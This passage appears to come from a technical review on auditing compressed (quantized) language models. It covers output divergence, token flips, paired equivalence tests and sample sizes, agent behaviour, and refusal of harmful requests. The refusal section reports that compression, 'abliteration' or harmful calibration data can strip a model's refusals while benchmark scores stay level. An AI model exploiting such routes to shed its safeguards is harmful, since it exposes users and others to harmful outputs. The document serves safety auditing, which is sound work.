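| Every compression method stays within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |
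| At single tokens, total variation and √KL keep their earlier ratio | 4 of 8 |
| The KL conversion factor is predictable to within 15% | 3 of 8 |

The prediction about total variation was easy to meet because it allowed a wide range, but the actual ratios (0.98 to 1.05) would also have fit a much narrower one. The prediction that failed everywhere was so strict that only 38% of the original model-and-text pairs would have met it.

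The second test was closer to what an auditor faces. It used three new models and four kinds of text, and it supplemented the simulated rounding with 38 real copies from low-precision software and published compressed files. The ratio stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for all but one of the real copies, an 8-bit copy of Mistral-Nemo that scored 0.85 on code. The median ratios on code for Granite (0.987) and Mistral-Nemo (0.905) also fell below the registered floor of 0.99. When Felicio used one kind of text to predict a model's flips on another, the error was 9.5% to 15.6% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL. Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10% for total variation.

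The evidence has two gaps that matter for audits of large models. The study has no usable results for FP8, a format that many current releases use, because FP8 copies produced invalid numbers in 10 of 12 runs. A follow-up on mixture-of-experts models found the same pattern, but the largest had 30 billion weights, about a hundredth of Kimi K3's.

### From one token to a whole answer

If each token flips independently with probability *f*, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens contains no flips is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a 3% flip rate and 200 tokens, that chance is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

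| Token flips | 1 token | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.7% | 94% | 55% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 3% | 97% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | practically 0% |

Rounding errors change few answers on a multiple-choice test that reads a single token, but they almost always change the text of written answers. Once the original and compressed models choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so there is little point in comparing the rest position by position.

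Independence is only a rough assumption, because flips cluster where the model is undecided. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, compared a small reasoning model with its 3-bit AWQ copy on mathematics problems and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between the KL at a position and the original model's uncertainty there. Some answers also contain many more undecided positions than others. If half of all answers have a flip rate of 1% and the other half 5%, the average is still 3%, but about 6.7% of 200-token answers have no flip, roughly thirty times the 0.2% in the table. The table's figure is therefore probably too low, but the conclusion that most long answers change still holds.

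Changed wording often leaves the result intact. In Du and colleagues' comparison of BF16 and FP16, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in both formats for only 26.2% of the 164 problems in the programming test HumanEval, but the code passed or failed alike on 97.6%. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, found something similar in open-ended answers from quantized models of 8 billion weights. The answers scored only 0.46 out of 1 on shared word order but 0.95 on similarity of meaning. The meaning score deserves some caution in a safety audit, because an average similarity score can stay high even when a single "not" reverses a sentence.

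Helcig and colleagues fed 15 answers by Qwen3-8B, 6,531 tokens in all, to a copy with 5.7 bits per weight and found 124 positions (1.9%) where the copy ranked a different token first. Every answer contained at least one such flip. They examined each flip and judged all 124 to be matters of style, such as synonyms and punctuation. But this was a mild compression, and after each flip the copy continued from the original's text, so the test did not show how the answer would have continued from the copy's token.

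A flip on a harmless-looking word can change the final answer. In the study by Lotfi and colleagues, the 3-bit copy diverged most on words like "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least on mathematical symbols. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, it reached the right solution and then abandoned it, compared with 19 such cases for the original. Making the hesitation words less probable reduced these errors by up to 58%, good evidence that flips on those words caused much of the harm. The model was tiny (1.5 billion weights) and the rounding was severe. At 4 bits, the model kept most of its accuracy.

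### Size, direction and cost

None of these measures shows whether a change made the model better or worse. Felicio reports two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL on a set of mathematics problems and nearly the same share of token flips, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, explain such cases with simple bookkeeping. Suppose that on a test of *N* questions the copy gets *g* right that the reference model got wrong, and gets *l* wrong that the reference model got right. Then

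$$\text{score}_{\text{copy}} = \text{score}_{\text{ref}} + \frac{g - l}{N}$$

The score depends on *g − l*, but KL mainly tracks *g + l*, the total number of item flips. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of the coding model Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all copies, higher KL went with a lower score (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from chance, but KL still correlated with total flips, at 0.94 and 0.55.

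This result looks stronger than it is because Nikolić and colleagues defined "closest" using a KL value below which the correlation with the score was not significant. In a fairer test, they repeated the analysis with all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. However, correlations shrink when the items compared are nearly alike, and the groups held just 18 and 22 copies. A high KL is a good warning that a copy is damaged, but KL gives little help in choosing between two good copies.

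The distance can even mislead about which copy lost more. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, ran five models at six precision levels on four tests. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, these are their results for two models in the simple 4-bit format Q4_0:

| Model | Total variation | Item flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | 0.560 | 4.84% | −0.2 points |
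| Mistral-7B | 0.030 | 4.08% | −1.9 points |

Teuken's total variation was almost nineteen times Mistral's, yet its accuracy hardly changed. Qamar and colleagues measured total variation over the whole vocabulary at the end of the prompt, while accuracy depends only on which of two given answers the model assigns the higher probability. Probability can shift among thousands of irrelevant tokens without changing which answer is more likely. Qamar and colleagues state that their distances do not directly establish correctness or safety.

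An auditor can sometimes predict which way quantization will shift a model's answers. A weight that fine-tuning moved by less than a rounding step may round back to its earlier value, which pushes the quantized copy towards the model as it was before fine-tuning. The reference model's score also limits how far the copy can shift in each direction. If the reference model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, the copy can refuse at most 10 that the reference model answered, but it can answer up to 990 that the reference model refused.

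## Benchmark comparisons and the number of questions they need

Most claims that a compressed model is as good as its original rest on the two models' average scores on the same test. The averages can match even when the models disagree on many questions, and chance alone can make the averages differ by a point or two. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the two models question by question.

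### Pairing the answers

Each question on a right-or-wrong test has one of four outcomes:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model right** | *d* | *b* |
| **Reference model wrong** | *c* | *a* |

The letters stand for shares of all questions. As before, the difference between the scores depends only on the questions lost and gained:

$$p_{\text{reference}} - p_{\text{compressed}} = b - c$$

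The share of item flips is *b + c*, and the two scores are identical whenever *b* equals *c*.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced the term "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They ran six quantization schemes on seven tests and found that accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

Gains and losses nearly balance, even though on a four-option test any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer would make it right only about one time in three by chance. Dutta and colleagues explain that the model is usually less sure of its wrong answers. They have a smaller lead over the second choice, so rounding changes them more easily. In a 4-bit copy of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.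 Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Then 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change, about 18 of which would become right by chance. That makes 48 flips between right and wrong, but a net loss of only 1.2 points. In practice, more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right, because the remaining options aren't equally likely, so the net loss is even smaller.

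A large number of flips does not by itself mean that the copy is worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions:

| Version | Change in score (points) | Item flips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model, same command again | +0.02 | 1.3% |
| 16-bit model on different GPUs | +0.14 | 2.7% |
| FP8 weights and activations | +0.04 | 8.7% |
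| 16-bit weights, 8-bit attention and cache | −0.79 | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% |

Even a plain rerun flipped 1.3% of the questions. The third and fourth versions had almost the same number of flips, but only the fourth lost accuracy. The published figures imply that about 1,240 of its answers went from right to wrong and about 1,040 from wrong to right. If the two kinds of flip were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than twice in 100,000 tries. This comparison is McNemar's test (1947), which ignores questions on which the models agree.

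### The public record

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) assembles 1,707 paired comparisons from published question-by-question results, each covering one model, one compressed copy and one test or part of a test. The models have between 1.3 billion and 405 billion weights. The median share of item flips was 12.0% and the median net change in score was 2.2 points, a ratio of about five to one. When the ratio is calculated separately for each comparison in which the score changed, the median is lower, at 3.85.

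In 145 comparisons, the copy's score was exactly the same as the original's, but 128 of these still contained flips. In the most extreme case, on a set of 198 MMLU questions, a copy of a 7-billion-weight model got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. A developer could truthfully report no change in accuracy, although about a third of the answers had changed between right and wrong. Exact ties are more likely on small tests. Half of the 145 comparisons had a flip rate of 7.2% or less.

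The older benchmark comparisons come from a public leaderboard, where hobbyists and other community members submitted compressed copies they had made of models from around 2023. The newer ones come from Red Hat, which released compressed copies of Llama 3.1 with its own test results.

| | Older community copies | Newer Red Hat copies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median item flips | 13.7% | 4.8% |
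| Median net change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Shown to be within 2 points of the original | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Shown to differ from the original | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

(The last three rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a copy can be measurably different and still within 2 points.)

The newer copies disturb the models about a third as much as the older ones do. This is an improvement, although the newer models are also larger on average. The ratio of flips to net change was nearly the same in the older part (5.22) and the newer part (5.19). In both parts, most of the tests were too small to show whether the copy was equivalent or different. These are the results people chose to publish, so the percentages don't describe compression in general. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same basic finding for other copies,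 from 8 bits down to 2, based on counts of the questions that both models answer correctly.

### Testing for equivalence

Finding no significant difference doesn't establish that an average score transfers between a model and its compressed copy, because the smaller the test, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. Suppose that on 100 questions, the copy misses four that the original answered correctly and correctly answers one that the original missed. The copy scores 3 points lower, but a four-to-one split is common by chance (*p* = 0.38), so the difference is not significant. The data are still compatible with a true loss of 6 points.

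An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the other side. The auditor assumes that the models differ by at least the equivalence margin *m* and gives up this assumption only if the data contradict it. The usual procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test asks whether the data rule out that the copy is worse by *m* or more, and the other whether they rule out that it is better by *m* or more. Both have to succeed at the 5% level. This amounts to calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it lies between −*m* and +*m*:

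$$(b - c) \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{(b + c) - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions. When the two scores are close, the second term under the root is negligible, and the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the flip rate. Treating the two scores as independent would overstate the uncertainty. Kübler and colleagues put the factor at about 2.2 for a model that gets half the questions right and a copy with a 10% flip rate.

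With a margin of 2 points, the FP8 copy of Llama-3.1-8B passes easily, since its interval runs from −0.3 to +0.4. The version with the 8-bit cache also passes, with an interval from −1.1 to −0.5. McNemar's test shows that this version is worse, but the loss is smaller than the margin. The 4-bit copy narrowly fails because its interval reaches −2.1.

Abbas and colleagues tested a 4-bit Gemma-3-1B on 2,000 HaluEval items, with 84 gained and 72 lost. The same calculation gives an interval of −0.4 to +1.6 points, so the average is equivalent within 2 points.

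### How many questions

Before running a test, the auditor can estimate how many questions it needs. Singh uses

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times f}{m^2}$$

where *f* is the expected flip rate and *m* the margin, both as fractions. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level, and the 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of passing when the two models' true averages are equal.

An auditor may want to know whether a 4-bit copy refuses harmful requests as often as the reference model. If he expects 5% of the requests to change outcome and considers a difference of 2 points immaterial, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.05 / 0.0004, or 773 requests. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, is too small because it has only 520. It is large enough for a margin of 3 points, which requires 344 requests, but a margin of 1 point requires 3,092. Running each of the 520 requests twice doesn't produce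 1,040 independent items, because the two runs share whatever makes that request easy or hard to refuse.

These numbers are somewhat low, even if the formula's assumptions hold. Using 0.842 gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of succeeding, but both have to succeed, and the chance of that is only 60% when the true difference is zero. Raising that chance to 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which increases every required number of requests by 39%. The auditor then needs 1,071 requests for a margin of 2 points and 476 for a margin of 3, so AdvBench still has enough requests for the 3-point margin.

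The comparison requires more requests if the models truly differ. If the copy refuses 1 point less often, the data have to distinguish a 1-point difference from a 2-point one, which raises the requirement at a 5% flip rate to about 3,100 requests. The flip rate may also be much higher than expected. In the 4-bit SmolLM2 that Abbas and colleagues tested, 28.1% of the harmful requests changed outcome. At that rate, comparing even two models with equal averages would require over 4,300 requests. A pilot run of about a hundred requests on both models gives a first estimate of the flip rate.

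For ordinary benchmarks, Singh took the flip rates from the public record. The requirements for a margin of 2 points, by the original formula, include these:

| Benchmark | Typical flip rate | Questions needed | Questions needed if flips are frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 681 |
| GPQA (science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,035 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 3,068 |
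| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 4,005 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 3,478 |

"Frequent" here means the upper quartile of the flip rates. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which is enough for a typical copy but not for one with many flips. Singh notes that GPQA needs fewer questions than MMLU although it is harder, and concludes that the number needed depends on flips, not difficulty. The formula supports this, but the difference between these two benchmarks is probably due in large part to the age of the copies. GPQA's flip rate comes from newer copies because the benchmark belongs to a later edition of the leaderboard, while MMLU was already on the leaderboard in 2023. Testing a current 4-bit copy on MMLU may therefore take fewer questions than the table lists.

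Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computing time by dropping questions that have the same outcome every time the original model runs. They ran the original Llama-3.1-8B ten times with some randomness on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 5,604 questions had the same outcome every time. Dropping such questions removed almost half the test but kept 86% of the 4-bit copy's flips. This is a good way to look for damage, but for an equivalence claim the auditor has to convert the result back to the full test, because the same number of net losses is a larger percentage of a shorter test.

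### Rare behaviours

A margin of 2 percentage points is too wide for a behaviour that occurs in 0.5% of answers. The two models would count as equivalent even if the reference model showed the behaviour in 1.5% of answers and the copy never did. The margin has to be small compared with the rate of the behaviour. With a margin of 0.2 points and a flip rate of 0.5%, the formula gives a sample size of more than 7,700 prompts, and it becomes unreliable when a test yields only a handful of flips.

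A better approach is to directly bound the share of prompts on which the copy behaves well but the reference model doesn't. If *n* random prompts run on both models show no such flips, the upper limit on this share is 3/*n*. With one flip the limit is 4.7/*n*, and with two it is 6.3/*n*. For 520 prompts, these limits are 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.2%. To get below 0.1%, an auditor needs 3,000 prompts with no flips.

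### What published claims report

Singh also examined 17 published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original, from papers on compression methods, official model pages and the documentation of serving software. One was ineligible because the recorded quotation did not appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

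None of the 16 released question-by-question results for the tests behind its claim, though three released them for other tests. If a developer published the reference model's result on every question, an auditor could run only the copy and still do a paired test.

Ten of the sixteen claims were nevertheless based on enough questions for a margin of 2 points. Five gave too little information for a numerical check. The remaining one, from the original GPTQ paper, used 1,838 questions where the formula requires 2,010, but that requirement depends on a flip rate that Singh had to estimate from the public record. None of the claims reported a flip rate, so readers can't verify them, though they may well be true.

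### Two copies at the same bit width

An auditor can often choose among several 4-bit copies and may pick the one with the best score. Singh made 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ copies of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Both methods used the same 128 passages of web text as calibration data, and Singh repeated this with five different random draws of passages. Singh then tested each copy on MMLU and 1,000 problems from GSM8K.

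In five of the eight combinations of model and test, which method scored better depended on the draw. On GSM8K, the two copies of Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 0.58 points on average, but 17.7% of the problems were answered correctly by one copy and incorrectly by the other. At that rate of flips, detecting a 2-point margin would require 2,730 problems. The median ratio of flips to net change across the eight combinations was 12.7, compared with 3.85 between copies and their originals.

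The MMLU results are more convincing than the GSM8K results because the choice of calibration passages changed the MMLU scores by more than the sampling of questions could explain. On GSM8K, 1,000 problems were too few to separate the two effects, and in three of the four models the gap between the methods was within the noise. Averaging over the five draws of passages also gave a much more stable ranking than any single draw. In an audit, the score of one 4-bit file therefore partly reflects the passages used to make it. Testing a second file made by the same method with different passages gives some idea of the size of this effect.

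### Average scores at 8 and 4 bits

Compressed models usually have average scores close to the original's. In October 2024, Red Hat reported on more than half a million evaluations of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, using two 8-bit schemes and one 4-bit scheme. On an older set of benchmarks, every compressed copy kept more than 99% of the original's average score. On a harder set, the copies kept close to 99% on average and never less than 96%. In programming tests, the 8-bit copies kept 99.9% and the 4-bit copies 98.9%. The harder set is the fairer test because Red Hat, which publishes these copies, had tuned the compression settings on the older benchmarks.

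Results for newer models are similar. Helcig and colleagues tested 4-bit copies on seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, running each with three random seeds. The copies kept 97.6% of the original's average score for Qwen3-8B, 99.1% for Qwen3-32B, 99.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 99.9% for the official 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B. An average can hide a large loss on one benchmark, and the Qwen3-8B loss comes mostly from a version of MMLU in which the model reasons before it answers. The copy's score fell from 71.2% to 60.0% on that benchmark, while on the other six it lost less than 2 points or gained.

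At 8 bits, losses are small but not always zero. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, an 8-bit integer copy of Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.6 points, clearly more than chance would explain, while an FP8 copy lost 0.2, which could have been chance. Developers still rarely distinguish real losses from chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares FP8 and NVFP4 copies with the 16-bit model on 22 benchmarks and notes that the observed differences were not statistically verified.

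Below 4 bits, the outcome depends heavily on the method and the test. *NariQ* (2026), which describes a method for such low bit widths, reports these scores for one model:

| Bits per weight | AIME (competition mathematics) | RealWorldQA (questions about photos) | MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.7% | 82.4% | 94.0% |
| 3.0 | 98.3% | 82.4% | 93.1% |
| 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.3% | 91.8% |
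| 2.0 | 86.0% | 80.9% | 90.6% |

An auditor who tested the 2-bit copy only on photos would have seen a loss of 1.5 points and missed the loss of almost 12 in mathematics.

### Long reasoning

When a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, rounding errors have more chances to affect the result. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming. With 8-bit weights and activations, or 4-bit weights alone, the best methods kept scores within about 1 point of the original model's. The smallest model lost 1.4 points at 4 bits and between 10.7 and 16.6 points at 3 bits, depending on the method. Scores fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on school mathematics.

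The results of Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, show how far a general benchmark can be from the ability that an auditor cares about. These are their figures for AWQ copies of two reasoning models:

| Copy | Reasoning tests (points) | General tests (points) | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | +0.7 | −0.3 | +8% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | −26.8 | −3.3 | +276% |
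| Qwen3-30B, 4 bits | −0.7 | −1.3 | +14% |
| Qwen3-30B, 3 bits | −6.4 | −4.3 | +33% |

Each benchmark had only 100 questions, or 30 for AIME, so the 4-bit differences are well within the noise, but the small model's collapse at 3 bits is larger than noise would explain.

Liu and colleagues found no increase in reasoning length in copies that kept their accuracy, which seems to contradict the last column. Helcig and colleagues used a larger sample, all 1,319 GSM8K problems with three seeds, and found that a 4-bit Qwen3-8B wrote 2.9% more reasoning than the original, a small but very clear difference. The extra length matters when the test software cuts off answers at a fixed length, because the copy then loses points on problems it might have solved.

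### Long inputs and other languages

The largest losses at 4 bits come from tests with very long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on tasks that included retrieving facts hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over all tasks, both 8-bit methods lost less than 1 point, while the 4-bit methods lost 1.8 (AWQ), 2.7 (GPTQ) and 6.9 (NF4). Losses grew with the length of the input.

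Averages over models are of little use here. On retrieval across 26 languages, the NF4 copy of Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points, while the NF4 copy of Qwen-2.5-72B, a model of nearly the same size, gained 0.6. NF4 is the default 4-bit method in some popular software, so an auditor may well use it without deciding to.

In the same retrieval test, the 4-bit methods lowered English scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points. NF4 lowered scores by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8.4 points in the four languages with the least text available (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested 55 languages and found that 4-bit compression often preserved translation quality for large models and widely used languages. Quality fell significantly for languages with little training text, especially at 2 bits.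 An English test of a compressed copy is therefore weak evidence of how the reference model performs in Swahili.

When asked to write short biographies, the 16-bit Llama-3.1-70B gave no checkable facts in 29% of its answers, and the NF4 copy gave none in 52%. A low score for factual accuracy may therefore mean that the copy declined to answer more often, which an audit of honesty should treat differently from false statements.

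### Agents

Tests of AI agents tend to use small samples because agents act in many steps, such as running programs or calling other software tools, so each test takes a long time. *UltraQuant* (2026) compares key-value caches at several precisions on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite. A MiniMax model solved 59 tasks with UltraQuant's 4-bit cache and 62 with the 16-bit cache. A Qwen model solved 24 with the 4-bit cache, 28 with the 16-bit cache, and 21 with an ordinary 8-bit cache. It is hard to explain why the 8-bit cache did worse than the 4-bit one except by chance or by peculiarities of the methods, and 100 tasks are too few to determine which.

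Comparisons with larger samples show little change in the final score. *Jet-QSparse* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention, pools three earlier comparisons of NVFP4 with 16 bits on programming and command-line tasks. The pooled difference is −0.04 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +2.1 and a 90% interval of about ±1.8, just inside a margin of 2 points. The pooled estimate is only a rough indication because the three comparisons differed in hardware and method, and one left out tasks that either version failed to complete.

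In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave 115 competitive programming problems to 4-bit copies of four coding models, three times each. They found no statistically significant loss for any model. But the share of problems solved by the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ, a relative drop of almost a quarter (*p* = 0.051). The lack of a significant difference does not show that quantization left the model's accuracy unchanged.

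The agents' way of working changed more clearly than the number of problems they solved. Over the three runs, the 16-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 27 problems, 17 without testing its program and 10 after testing and revising it. Its AWQ copy solved 25, all with testing. An auditor who studied only the copy would have wrongly described how the original works.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a final score can hide changes caused by quantization. On the telephone company cases in τ²-bench, a simulated customer help desk, a 4-bit copy of Gemma-4-31B completed 65.4%, compared with 66.7% for the 16-bit model. But the share of tool calls that named a tool the model did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per case, and the agent usually recovered within that limit. When Jang and colleagues counted only cases with at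 most two failed calls as successes, the gap widened from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points.

Damage on this scale occurred in one of the ten tested combinations of model and task area. A second combination showed a much smaller increase in errors, and the 8-bit copies showed no such increase in any telephone case. The 4-bit Gemma made the same kinds of mistakes as the 16-bit original. Only 0.18% of its calls to missing tools used a name that the original had never tried. In this example, the list of failures transfers very well, but their rate is off by a factor of two.

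Quantization can raise or lower the rate at which a model invents names of software packages. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen coding models of five sizes for installation commands in the programming language Go. For the smallest model, the share of packages that do not exist rose from 53.6% to 98.8% at 4 bits on one set of prompts. For the 7-billion-weight model, it fell from 34.0% to 10.2% on another set, which contained 5,435 questions. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install the package, so an audit of the quantized 7-billion-weight model would have badly understated a security risk in the original.

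The wording of a prompt can change which quantized copy of a model scores better. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit copies of two models on how well they recover when a tool is temporarily unavailable. The 8-bit Qwen copy's recovery rate was 35 percentage points higher than the 4-bit copy's under one prompt and 50 points lower under another.

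## Tests of refusal and harmful answers before and after compression

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and safety audits often measure how reliably the models refuse. An 8-bit copy usually refuses about as often as its original. For 4-bit copies, published results range from no change to the loss of most refusals, and some copies refuse more often than the original.

The 8-bit results agree across quite different studies. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found no significant change in any 8-bit copy after correcting for the number of tests. In Kadadekar's experiments, which used an AI judge to score refusals, the largest 8-bit change was 2.6 points. Abbas and colleagues also measured how often models refused harmless requests, and found no significant 8-bit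 change in any model. Individual answers are less stable. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit rounding changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of requests, although the overall rate never moved by more than 1.2 points.

### Compression methods and calibration data

The 4-bit compression method that is safest for one model can be the least safe for another. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, selected 1,067 difficult questions from an existing safety collection and measured the share of safe answers. An AI judge that agreed with human experts 92% of the time labelled the answers. The original Llama-3.1-8B gave 93.1% safe answers, and its 4-bit copy made with QUIK, a method that leaves some important weights unrounded, gave 93.3%. But the QUIK copy of Mistral-7B was the least safe of that model's 4-bit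 copies, at 76.4% compared with 84.8% for the original. AWQ, another method, lowered the share of safe answers by 3.6 points for Llama but only 1.7 for Mistral. The study later grew to 66 compressed copies of four models, and no method was consistently the safest.

Kharinaev and colleagues also tested an "abliterated" Llama, a version with its tendency to refuse deliberately removed. Five linguists judged 37% of its answers unsafe, compared with 7% for the original. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, both versions averaged 73.9%. A compressed copy that keeps its score on such a test could therefore have lost its tendency to refuse.

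The calibration data used in compression can affect refusals more than the rounding does. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B with four methods, three of which also train the model on example text. The uncompressed Llama complied with only 0.3% of harmful AdvBench requests. After 4-bit compression with AQLM, one of those three methods, it complied with 18.5% when the examples were ten harmless conversations and 77.4% when they were ten harmful ones.

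The 8-bit AQLM copies were almost as bad, at 17.1% and 75.3%. Since 8-bit rounding hardly affects refusals in most other studies, the training probably caused most of this damage. An auditor who downloads a compressed file from an unknown publisher can't tell from the bit width whether the model had such training.

In the same study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues list a compliance rate of 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama, which they tested under an attack that varies how the software draws tokens. The starting point under that attack was 29.8%, so the rise is 12.6 points, not the 42 points suggested by a comparison with 0.3%. The compliance rate of the 8-bit AWQ copy rose by 9.3 points, one of the few signs that 8-bit rounding of the weights can weaken refusals when someone attacks the model.

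### Stable quality with fewer refusals

Kadadekar's study covers 51 combinations of model and format, including six baselines. Nine copies kept their quality but lost refusals, with losses ranging from 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ.

| Format | Copies | Kept quality but lost at least 10 points of refusal | Largest change in refusal, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
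| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The third column is based on refusal counts from a keyword detector. By that count, the Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.2-3B lost 10 points, so the format did slightly worse than the last column suggests. Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures across each model's copies. All 36 pairs of measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, so no quality score could serve as a general warning.

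Kadadekar warns against extending these results from models with about 7 billion weights or fewer to models with 13 or 70 billion. The baseline for the two 7B models was itself an 8-bit copy.

A medical study supports the finding that compression can affect quality and refusals differently. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, gave 450 harmful medical requests to five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using the same software and each model's own chat template at every precision. After 4-bit GPTQ compression, Qwen2.5-7B kept almost all its accuracy on medical questions but refused 17.8% fewer requests. This decrease is relative. No model refused more than 74.9% of the requests at 16 bits, so Qwen's refusal rate fell by at most about 13 percentage points. Meditron-7B had a larger relative drop of 28.3%, from 46 refusals to 33.

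Kadadekar proposes a quick screen for dangerous copies, the Refusal Template Stability Index. An intact model tends to open its refusals with the same few words, such as "I can't assist with". Damaged copies used more varied openings and wrote longer refusals. The index adds up four such changes:

$$\text{index} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

The four features are the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share with a unique opening, the overall variety of openings, and the average length. Each *φ* is the size of a feature's change from the baseline, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all copies. The weight *w* is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index marked 23 of the 45 copies as low risk and flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline case.

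That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same 45 copies. Leaving out one copy at a time and recalculating the weights gave the same result, but this doesn't test the choice of features. The index also requires the reference model's refusals, so an auditor who can run only the compressed copy can't calculate it.

### Llama-3.2-1B in two studies

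The two largest drops in refusals in Kadadekar's experiments occurred in Llama-3.2-1B, where the AWQ copy lost 62 points and the GPTQ copy lost 68. Abbas and colleagues compressed the same model to 4 bits with NF4 and found no comparable drop. Their largest loss of refusals in any model was 18.5 points, in SmolLM2-1.7B. On harmless requests, the NF4 copy of Llama-3.2-1B became 5.2 points more likely to refuse.

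Part of the gap comes from how refusals were counted. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), the project report behind Kadadekar's paper, gives this model's refusal rates as measured by a keyword detector and by an AI judge. It also lists the software that ran each version.

| Version of Llama-3.2-1B | Software | Refusals, keyword detector | Refusals, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Ollama | 93.6% | 100.0% |
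| Q4_K_M | Ollama | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| Q2_K | Ollama | 36.8% | 97.7% |
| AWQ | Transformers | 31.8% | 62.6% |
| GPTQ | Transformers | 25.5% | 55.7% |

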